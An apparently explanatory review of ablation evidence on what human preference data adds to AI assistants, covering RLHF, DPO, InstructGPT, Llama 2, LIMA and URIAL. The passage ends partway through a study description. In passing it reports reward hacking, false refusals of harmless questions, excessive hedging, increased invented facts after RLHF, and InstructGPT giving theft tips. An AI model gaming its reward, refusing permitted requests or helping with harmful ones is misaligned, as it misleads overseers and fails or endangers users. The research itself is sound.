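# How much human preference data contributes to the quality and safety of AI assistants: the evidence from ablation studies

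## How an assistant is trained and what an ablation can isolate

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start as base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A base model contains a lot of knowledge, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers add that behaviour in post-training, using example answers, choices between answers, written rules, and tasks whose results a program can check. Human preference data consists of choices people have made between two answers to the same prompt.

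Using human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026. Language models can now also choose between answers, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Researchers try to settle whether human labels improve an assistant's quality and safety enough to justify the extra cost by training the same model with and without them. What such an experiment can show depends on where in training the labels are used and on what else changes when they are removed.

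### From base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training sequence that most later work adapts. OpenAI used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The sequence is easiest to follow with a single prompt, such as "Which household cleaners should I never mix with bleach?"

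A base model given a question about cleaning may well continue with more questions about cleaning, since questions on web pages often come in lists. Similarly, when the OpenAI team asked GPT-3, in French, for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments instead of a story.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this problem. A contractor writes a good answer to the bleach question, called a demonstration: "Ammonia, and acids such as vinegar or descaler. Either mixture gives off a poisonous gas." Training adjusts the model to make each successive word of the demonstration more probable after the prompt, and does the same for thousands of other prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT). The resulting model answers questions in the right form, though not always well.

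Next, the developer asks the SFT model the bleach question twice. The model picks its words partly by chance, so the two answers differ. Answer A names ammonia and vinegar and mentions the gas. Answer B reads "I'm sorry, but I can't help with questions about dangerous chemicals." B is a false refusal, meaning it declines a harmless request because the request looks harmful. A contractor reads both and marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair. For about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time instead of two, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

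The label is only relative. If A had omitted the vinegar, the contractor would probably still have chosen it over B. Lambert notes that a model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Relative labels are easier to collect than demonstrations because comparing two answers takes less skill than writing a good one.

In the last step, the developer updates the model to make answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely. There are two common ways to do this.

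### The reward model, the penalty and DPO

The older way starts by training a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In notation adapted from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), it is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

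Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to answer $y$, so $\Delta$ is the winner's lead over the loser. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

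Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+0.368) = 0.73$, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A. The contractor preferred A, so the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the contractor had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores much harder in the other direction.

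Pairwise data can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 therefore give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart. A high score predicts that an answer would beat the alternatives, but it does not guarantee that the answer is true or safe.

The developer then uses the reward model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The objective is

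$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the assistant in training, called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. This stage uses only the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, since the policy writes the answers itself. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's answer probabilities are from the reference model's and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

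In the bleach example, the assistant writes a new answer during this stage, C, which adds rubbing alcohol to the list. The reward model gives C a score of 1.9, although no person has read it. If C is now ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$ and the net reward is 1.67. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in early work, then makes answers with a high net reward more probable. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 unlabeled prompts.

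The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences. Its training pairs came mostly from the SFT model, so its scores are least reliable on text that the SFT model would rarely write. Without the penalty, the policy might produce odd text that happens to score well, a failure called reward hacking.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the objective just given:

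$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it replaces the reward model's score with $s_\theta(y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability at the start of training. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference between A and B is 50%. To reach 73% with $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of A has to grow about 22,000 times as much as that of B. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, this takes an increase of only about 22% per word in a fifty-word answer.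 Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order.

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning also uses new answers that the reward model scores. In both methods, the calculation is the same whether a contractor, a language model or a rule-checking program chose $y_w$. Using labels from a language model is called AI feedback. Reinforcement learning with these labels is called RLAIF, and with human labels it is called RLHF.

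Post-training in 2026 has more stages than this. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that begins with SFT on nine million examples, followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. The early rounds use rewards that a program can verify. Preference training comes last because its reward is the easiest to game. In that stage, the win rate on the creative-writing part of a benchmark of open-ended prompts rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. The Amazon team calls the stage RLHF but commissioned no new human annotation for any part of the recipe. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that what people call RLHF does not always involve humans or reinforcement learning.

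Some developers skip the preference stage. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, this is common in work on reasoning and agents where a program can check the result. The question is therefore mainly how much preference labels contribute to the rest of an assistant's behaviour, such as its tone, judgement, usefulness on open-ended requests, and what it declines to do.

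### Where people contribute

Human influence enters at six separate points, and labels are only one of them.

- Prompts. Somebody has to ask about bleach. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and contractors made up the first batch themselves. Lambert names prompt writing as the main other use of paid human work today, along with very hard tasks.
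- Demonstrations. For InstructGPT contractors wrote them. The Amazon team took all of theirs from 17 public datasets, several of which already contained answers from other models.
- Labels. About 40 contractors labelled InstructGPT's comparisons. Any two of them agreed 73% of the time, and for cost reasons most comparisons went to a single person.
- Labelling instructions. Researchers decide what "better" means and rule on the edge cases. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data. With instructions that put caution first, the same contractor might have chosen the refusal, answer B.
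- Written principles. A language model that labels pairs works from a text that people wrote. Rafailov and colleagues describe such a rubric as a weak form of human supervision. One version of the labelling prompt that Lee and colleagues tested closely resembled the rating instructions that human annotators get.
- Final evaluation. People often judge the finished models too. OpenAI's contractors did, and for this purpose they had the opposite priorities from before: truthfulness and harmlessness now came ahead of helpfulness.

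An experiment that replaces human labels with a model's labels leaves the other five human inputs in place. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, for example, the AI-labelled runs used prompts from datasets that people had built, and human raters judged the outcome. The team also chose its labelling prompts by checking which ones agreed best with existing human labels, so a few thousand human choices shaped the AI feedback. The labelling model also retains whatever it learned from people in its own training. When a study reports that an assistant does as well "without human feedback", the phrase nearly always means without human labels on the training pairs.

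Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Researchers outside the companies that build commercial assistants therefore run their experiments on smaller open models and public datasets.

### Ablations, confounds and three kinds of comparison

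An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one ingredient of a system and keeps the rest fixed. The computer scientist Allen Newell borrowed the term in the 1970s from biology, where it means removing part of an organism to find out what that part does. A confound is any other difference between two runs that could explain their different results. If a run trained on AI labels also had twice as many preference pairs as the run trained on human labels, the number of pairs is a confound, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the labels.

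Unequal tuning is an easily overlooked confound. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of papers that credited new network designs with gains that actually came from better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best. Preference training also has settings to tune, such as $\beta$. A researcher who finds a good $\beta$ for the human-labelled run and reuses it for the AI-labelled run biases the comparison in favour of the human labels.

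Lipton and Steinhardt also warn that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. One reason is that it measures what a component adds to one particular combination of training data and methods. If the demonstrations already include many well-judged refusals, removing the labels that concern refusals may change nothing, even though those labels would have taught the model to refuse if the demonstrations had not.

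Most of the evidence on preference data comes from one of three comparisons.

**Adding a preference stage to SFT.** The researcher gives a copy of an SFT model preference training, then compares it with the original. In the bleach example, one model has learned only from the contractor's written answer, and the other has also learned from the choice of A over B. Both must start from the same SFT checkpoint and face the same evaluation. Even then, the comparison measures the effect of the whole stage, because the second model has also had more training on more prompts. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a unit of total computing work), compared with 4.9 for its SFT counterpart. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researcher needs another run with the same prompts and a similar amount of extra training but no preference labels, such as more SFT.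 The baseline should also be free of preference data, but it isn't always. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its score from the reward model, so human preferences had a small influence on the baseline too.

**Swapping the source of the labels.** This ablation keeps the prompt and answers A and B the same but has a language model choose between them instead of the contractor. In the notation of *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), each pair can have a human label $Z$ or an AI label $\widehat{Z}$, and AI feedback is biased wherever the probability of preferring one answer differs between the two sources. This design comes closest to isolating human judgement. It requires the same pairs in the same number, the same starting model, the same algorithm tuned with equal care, and an evaluator independent of both sources. A judge model that labelled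 the training pairs should not also score the finished assistants.

Lee and colleagues met most of these conditions. They trained reward models of the same size on the same datasets, once with the original human labels and once with AI labels, and started the policies from the same model. But their AI labels were probabilities, such as 0.6 against 0.4, and so carried some information about close calls that a bare choice leaves out. Comparing equal numbers of labels shows which kind is more useful per label. To find out which is the better purchase, a study should hold the budget fixed instead, because at a tenth of the price a developer would buy many more AI labels.

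**Swapping the whole dataset.** The researcher trains the same SFT model on one published preference dataset, then on another, and compares the results. The bleach pair may be gone, replaced by a pair about Python code from two unrelated models. Ivison and colleagues did this with 14 datasets, keeping the starting model and the algorithm (DPO) the same. The datasets range from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. Even two sets from the same project, AlpacaFarm, differ in size as well as labels. The human-labeled set has 9,686 pairs and the GPT-4-labeled set has 19,465.

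If the starting model, algorithm and evaluation are held fixed, a comparison of datasets can indicate which one works better for that model. It is evidence about human labels only if the datasets also match in size, range of prompts and quality of answers, including how closely the answers resemble what the model being trained would write.

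## What RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning in InstructGPT and Llama 2

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) are the best-known cases of a developer adding a preference stage to an SFT model. Both companies reported that RLHF made the assistant much better. OpenAI ran its base, SFT and RLHF models through the same tests, so readers can roughly separate the gain from demonstrations from the gain from preferences. Meta published win rates for successive versions of its model, but several things changed between versions, which makes the gain from preferences harder to isolate.

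In 2020, before either project, Stiennon and colleagues used the same sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and PPO to train models that summarize text. InstructGPT extended the method to the full range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is no single correct answer to check against.

### Win rates against GPT-3 and against the SFT model

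The best-known results from Ouyang and colleagues compare InstructGPT with its base model, GPT-3. The team trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when each prompt began with worked examples to encourage it to follow instructions, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained on neither demonstrations nor preference labels, so all three results measure the combined effect of both.

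Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model shows what the preference stage added. Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B SFT model 73.4% of the time (±2 points). InstructGPT won about 2.8 comparisons for each one it lost to the SFT model, compared with 5.7 for each one it lost to GPT-3. The gain from preference training was therefore large, but considerably smaller than the comparison with GPT-3 suggests. Ouyang and colleagues left the 73.4% out of the list of main findings in the conference version of their paper, but kept the ranking, which from worst to best was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, SFT, and the PPO models.

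These win rates come from separate comparisons and are not on a common scale, so subtracting one from another is misleading. InstructGPT beat the prefixed GPT-3 71% of the time and the SFT model 73% of the time. Subtracting these figures would suggest that the SFT model was no better than GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix, but the paper's graph places the SFT model clearly higher.

The contractors who graded the models had also supplied the training data, so they may have favored outputs that reflected their own tastes. OpenAI checked this by hiring a second group of graders who had produced none of the data, and their rankings were similar. The team also trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the contractors at a time. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were in the training set. The gain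 therefore extends beyond the people who made the labels, at least to others recruited through the same two agencies.

A larger quantity of supervised data did not by itself produce a better model. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which had learned from only 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won 26.8%. Both collections consist largely of tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification, which OpenAI's customers seldom requested. The result indicates that demonstrations have to resemble the requests an assistant will get. It does not show what another 30,000 demonstrations of that kind would have done.

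The contractors' instructions also affect how to read the 73.4% win rate. The labels used to train the reward model put helpfulness first, whereas the grading behind the win rates put truthfulness and harmlessness first. This probably made little difference, because the priorities conflict only when a helpful answer would be harmful or false. Violent content, harmful advice and similar problems were so rare in the test prompts that the team found no statistically significant differences between models on them. The win rate is therefore good evidence about everyday usefulness but very weak evidence about safety.

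### Truthfulness, invented facts and toxicity

OpenAI's January 2022 blog post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, includes a table of narrower measures for all three kinds of model.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with language suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Answers with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
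| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

Demonstrations account for 7 of the 9 points gained on suitable language. The other rows show no common pattern, and the preference stage made the model worse on one of them.

**Invented facts.** This measure covers tasks such as summarizing a passage, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Fine-tuning on demonstrations cut the rate of invention from GPT-3's 41% to 8%, and RLHF then raised it to 17%. The paper also gives a figure of 21% for InstructGPT, which its summary compares with GPT-3's 41%. The SFT model invented facts less than half as often as InstructGPT, but someone who read only the summary would conclude that RLHF had halved the rate.

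OpenAI did not explain the increase. The SFT model may have written shorter answers, which had fewer details to get wrong, and contractors may have chosen fuller answers without checking every detail. A bias towards length affects many preference studies. Another possibility is that the labelling instructions, which put helpfulness first, led contractors to tolerate invented details.

In 2024, Lin, Gao and colleagues reported problems with both stages. They found that standard SFT followed by reinforcement learning often leads a model to state more false facts, and that training on knowledge the model did not already have can encourage this. OpenAI's 8% figure comes from tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, so the two results are compatible. But the benefit of demonstrations on those tasks may not carry over to questions a model has to answer from memory.

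**Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. All of the improvement on it came at the preference stage. Automatic scores for the 175B models, in the paper's appendix, suggest why. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, SFT raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but raised the share that were both true and informative only from 25% to 27%, so most of the additional true answers were uninformative. InstructGPT's answers were true 71% of the time, and both true and informative 69% of the time.

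These automatic scores overstate the gains from PPO, as two of the benchmark's creators pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues, who thank them in the acknowledgements. Human graders found significant but small improvements over GPT-3, and they rated the 1.3B InstructGPT slightly below a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the conference version they wrote only "more often". The wording of the prompt also matters a lot. When the researchers told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the 175B InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers dropped to 32%, compared with 21% for the SFT model.

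**Toxicity.** An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the models' continuations of sentences from the web. The figures in the table match the paper's figures for the 175B models when prompted to continue politely and respectfully. Nearly all of the small reduction came from demonstrations. Without the request for politeness, the SFT model scored 0.211, and InstructGPT (0.234) was no better than GPT-3 (0.231). When the prompt asked for the most biased and offensive language possible, the SFT model scored 0.256, GPT-3 0.285 and InstructGPT 0.400.

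Human graders also found the SFT model the least toxic of the three on this test. But they liked its continuations least, and the researchers suspected that many were very short or broken. A model that writes almost nothing gets a good toxicity score, so even the effect of demonstrations on toxicity is uncertain.

InstructGPT scored high on the offensive prompts because preference training had made it better at doing what users asked. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT offered practical tips. The researchers attribute this to prioritizing helpfulness in the training labels. The labelling instructions did not tell contractors to make an exception for requests like this one. The researchers call the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

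Excessive hedging, a less harmful flaw, seems to have the same origin. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. They suspect that the contractors therefore favoured hedged answers, and that the reward model learned to do the same.

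### Other differences between the two InstructGPT runs

InstructGPT differs from the SFT baseline in more than the use of preference labels. One difference is that PPO started from a separate SFT model. The baseline was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, while PPO's starting model was trained on them for two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. This difference is probably minor, because OpenAI tried several starting models and found that the choice had little effect on the final model's ratings.

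The final model also trained on more pretraining text during PPO, with eight pretraining examples for every answer it generated. The team added this text because PPO alone had damaged other abilities. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test scored out of 100, the 175B GPT-3 got 64, the SFT model 58 and the plain PPO model 44. With pretraining text mixed in, the PPO model's score recovered to 60. Contractors liked the PPO models about equally with and without the mixture, so the mixture cannot explain the 73% win rate. It does affect narrower measures such as the automatic version of TruthfulQA, on which the plain PPO model scored 75% and the final model 69%.

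The researchers also tuned the two methods unequally. They chose the learning rate for PPO using contractors' ratings of the resulting models, but chose the SFT baseline by its reward-model score. Ratings also varied with $\beta$, the strength of the penalty. They were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The gain from PPO therefore depended on a well-chosen penalty as well as on the labels.

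According to OpenAI, the models that customers used were trained on the same human feedback, but with a "slightly different training method". Customers' satisfaction with those models is therefore not direct evidence about the PPO runs in the InstructGPT paper.

### Llama 2's demonstrations and comparisons

Meta's project used a much higher ratio of comparisons to demonstrations. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe starting SFT with public instruction data and finding much of it lacking in quality and variety. Results improved notably when the team set aside millions of those examples and instead used several thousand written by hired annotators. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

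The researchers stopped collecting demonstrations because of an informal check. They compared annotators' answers with the SFT model's on 180 examples and found that the model's were often as good, so they shifted more of the annotation effort to preference comparisons. Annotators eventually made 1,418,091 of these, or about 51 for each demonstration.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model and chose one. The annotator also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used this extra information in the reward model's loss:

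$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is large when the annotator saw a clear difference and small when the answers were close. The two answers about bleach have scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which give a loss of 0.31 without a margin. A margin of 1 would raise the loss to 0.69, and training would push the scores further apart. Adding the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs with a clear winner. (Meta trained a separate reward model for safety.) The four-point scale carries more information than a simple choice between A and B, so it may account for part of whatever Meta gained from its labels.

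For most of the project Meta did not use PPO. It used rejection sampling, which works as follows. The current model writes $K$ answers to a prompt. The reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps only the best:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_k,\; k=1,\dots,K} r_\phi(x, y_k)$$

The model then trains on $y^{*}$ with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as it would on a demonstration, so human preferences enter only through the choice of $y^{*}$. The potential gain is the gap between the best answer's score and the median score, which grows as the model generates more answers. Most of the Llama 2 versions labelled "RLHF" were therefore trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers that a model wrote and a reward model selected. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these answers, and the smaller models trained on the ones selected from its output.

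### Win rates from SFT to RLHF-V5

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and measured each one's win rate against ChatGPT. With Meta's own reward models as judges, the win rate passed 50% on both helpfulness and harmlessness after RLHF-V3. Meta acknowledged that these judges might favour Llama 2, since it had trained the model to score well with them, so it repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2's lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

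Human graders put the 70B model barely ahead of ChatGPT. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three graders each, it won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Ignoring ties, it won about 53%. The prompts differed from those in the GPT-4 comparison and included no coding or reasoning, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the lead shrank as the judge became more independent of the training. These human ratings also compare the finished model with other companies' models, so they do not provide a human win rate for RLHF-V5 over the SFT model comparable to InstructGPT's 73%.

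The curve rises from SFT to RLHF-V5, and it is tempting to read it as the effect of more and more human preference data. But at least five things changed along the way:

- New comparisons arrived every week, and they covered answers from the newest version of the model. Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model quickly loses accuracy on answers unlike those it has seen.
- The reward models improved, and each version learned from the best one available at the time.
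- The annotators wrote new prompts with every batch, so later versions trained on a wider range of requests.
- The source of the selected answers changed. Up to RLHF-V3, each version learned only from answers by the version before it. RLHF-V3 turned out to be worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, and from then on the team included the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports considerable improvement from this step but gives no figures.
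- The algorithm changed. After RLHF-V4 the team added PPO on top of rejection sampling. After RLHF-V3 it had also added a separate fine-tuning method that helps the model keep to an instruction over a long conversation.

Only some of these changes depend on human labels. Keeping the best older answers, for example, needs no new labels. To measure the effect of the labels, Meta would have had to retrain RLHF-V5 with the final algorithm and prompts but only the comparisons available at RLHF-V1. The Llama 2 paper includes a roughly similar experiment for safety data, which provides evidence about refusals.

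The closest thing to a controlled measurement for helpfulness is a test of reward models. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of its comparison data and measured how often they agreed with annotators on held-out pairs. Accuracy rose with more data and had not levelled off at the largest amount. Touvron and colleagues infer that better reward models lead directly to a better assistant, other things being equal, but they did not train assistants with the weaker reward models to check. The added data was also newer, and therefore probably closer to the answers in the later test pairs, so some of the rise may be due to newer comparisons rather than more of them.

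The final helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on 63.2% of the helpfulness pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where the annotator had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7% where the difference was negligible. A reward model with this modest overall accuracy can evidently still guide training, because most of its errors are on pairs where the choice hardly matters.

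### Whether human preferences caused the gains

InstructGPT gives good evidence that adding the whole preference stage produces answers that people like better. To conclude that human preferences caused the improvement, one would have to rule out two simpler explanations.

The gains from RLHF may have come from additional human work of any kind, rather than from preference data in particular. OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations for 13,000 prompts and then ranked answers for another 33,000. Neither OpenAI nor Meta tested what would have happened if annotators had kept writing demonstrations instead of comparing answers, although Meta's annotators produced over a million comparisons after they stopped writing demonstrations. Meta's check of 180 examples found that annotators could no longer reliably outdo the model, so further demonstrations would plausibly have added little. That finding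 is a sensible basis for deciding how to spend an annotation budget, but much weaker evidence that preference data caused the gains. The poor results from FLAN, T0 and Meta's discarded public data do not show whether more demonstrations would have helped, because those examples differed from the annotators' demonstrations in kind as well as number.

The second is that the labels could have come from a model. Neither team tested this by training an assistant on the same pairs with AI labels. OpenAI described the training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. This gives some reason to think that AI labels might have worked. If training on the labels mainly changes which of its existing behaviours a model uses, then any labeller that can recognize the better behaviour might be good enough. Such a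 labeller was hard to find in early 2022, because GPT-3 itself often failed to follow an instruction, let alone judge how well another model had followed one.

In 2023 Meta tested GPT-4 as a labeller but did not train on its labels. When asked to choose the better of two answers, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, compared with 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness reward model, and on 58.1% of the safety pairs, compared with 64.5% for its safety reward model. The reward models had therefore learned something from the human labels that GPT-4's choices did not reproduce. Part of it may have been good judgement that GPT-4 lacked, and part may have been the particular habits and guidelines of Meta's annotators. Only the good judgement would make for a better assistant, and the two cannot be separated using agreement rates.

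The same test also included two public reward models trained on preference data that other projects had collected about other models' answers. They agreed with Meta's annotators on 52.8% and 53.8% of the helpfulness pairs, well below GPT-4, which had not been trained for the task. Any advantage Meta's own labels had therefore did not come simply from their being preference data.

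## How far supervised fine-tuning goes without preference labels

Better demonstrations might have closed part of the gap between InstructGPT and its SFT baseline. In 2023 two research groups tested how good an assistant could be without a preference stage. One fine-tuned a base model on a thousand carefully chosen examples, while the other did no training and put three examples in the prompt.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

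*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples in the right style should be enough for the later training.

LIMA is a version of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without preference labels. The researchers took 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 examples in the tone of a helpful assistant, and added 50 from a collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. LIMA won or tied 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

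These assistants had different base models, so the results do not show what RLHF would have added to LIMA. LIMA can be compared more directly with Alpaca 65B, which had the same base model. LIMA did better, even though Alpaca was trained on far more demonstrations (52,000). Smaller experiments with a 7B model also suggested that the quality of demonstrations matters more than their number. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised ChatGPT's rating of the model by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no difference.

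LIMA used no preference labels, but human preferences still influenced its training data. For each Stack Exchange question, LIMA took the top-voted answer and required a score of at least 10, so thousands of readers had in effect already compared the answers.

### URIAL: three examples and no training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of post-training on each token (a word or part of a word). They had a chat model write an answer, then gave the base model the question and the answer up to each point and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama 2 7B, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were mainly stylistic or cautionary, such as "However" and "cannot".

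This count understates how much post-training can change an answer, because the base model always continues from text that the chat model has already written. Whether a reply to the bleach question opens with "Ammonia" or "I'm sorry" largely determines the rest, so a couple of changed tokens can turn a useful answer into a refusal. The measured differences were largest in the first few positions.

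They then tried to get the same effect from a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all, in front of the user's question. The examples restate the question, give detailed points and end with a short summary, and one of them responds to a harmful request. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary prompts on five qualities from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. The average scores were:

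| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With three examples in its prompt, the 70B model scored slightly higher than the chat version, which Meta had built with over a million human comparisons. However, the best version of GPT-4 scored 4.80 on the same test, only 0.06 points above the prompted Llama 2, which leaves little room to measure what preference training adds. The open models, with or without URIAL, were clearly behind GPT-4 on coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues say that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

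### How a weak baseline inflates the value of AI feedback

By early 2024, many open projects had fine-tuned a base model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, and reported a large gain from the second stage. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the gain came from bringing in GPT-4 rather than from using preferences, and tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

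1. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers. They had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts, which gave them demonstrations of different quality for identical requests.
2. For the usual baseline, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
3. For the usual AI-feedback recipe, they fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the rest, they paired a GPT-3.5 answer with one from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4 choose between them, and trained on the pairs with DPO.
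4. For a stronger baseline, they fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference stage.
5. Finally, they repeated the AI-feedback recipe with GPT-4 supplying the demonstrations as well as the labels.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 test questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark with those of an older OpenAI model.

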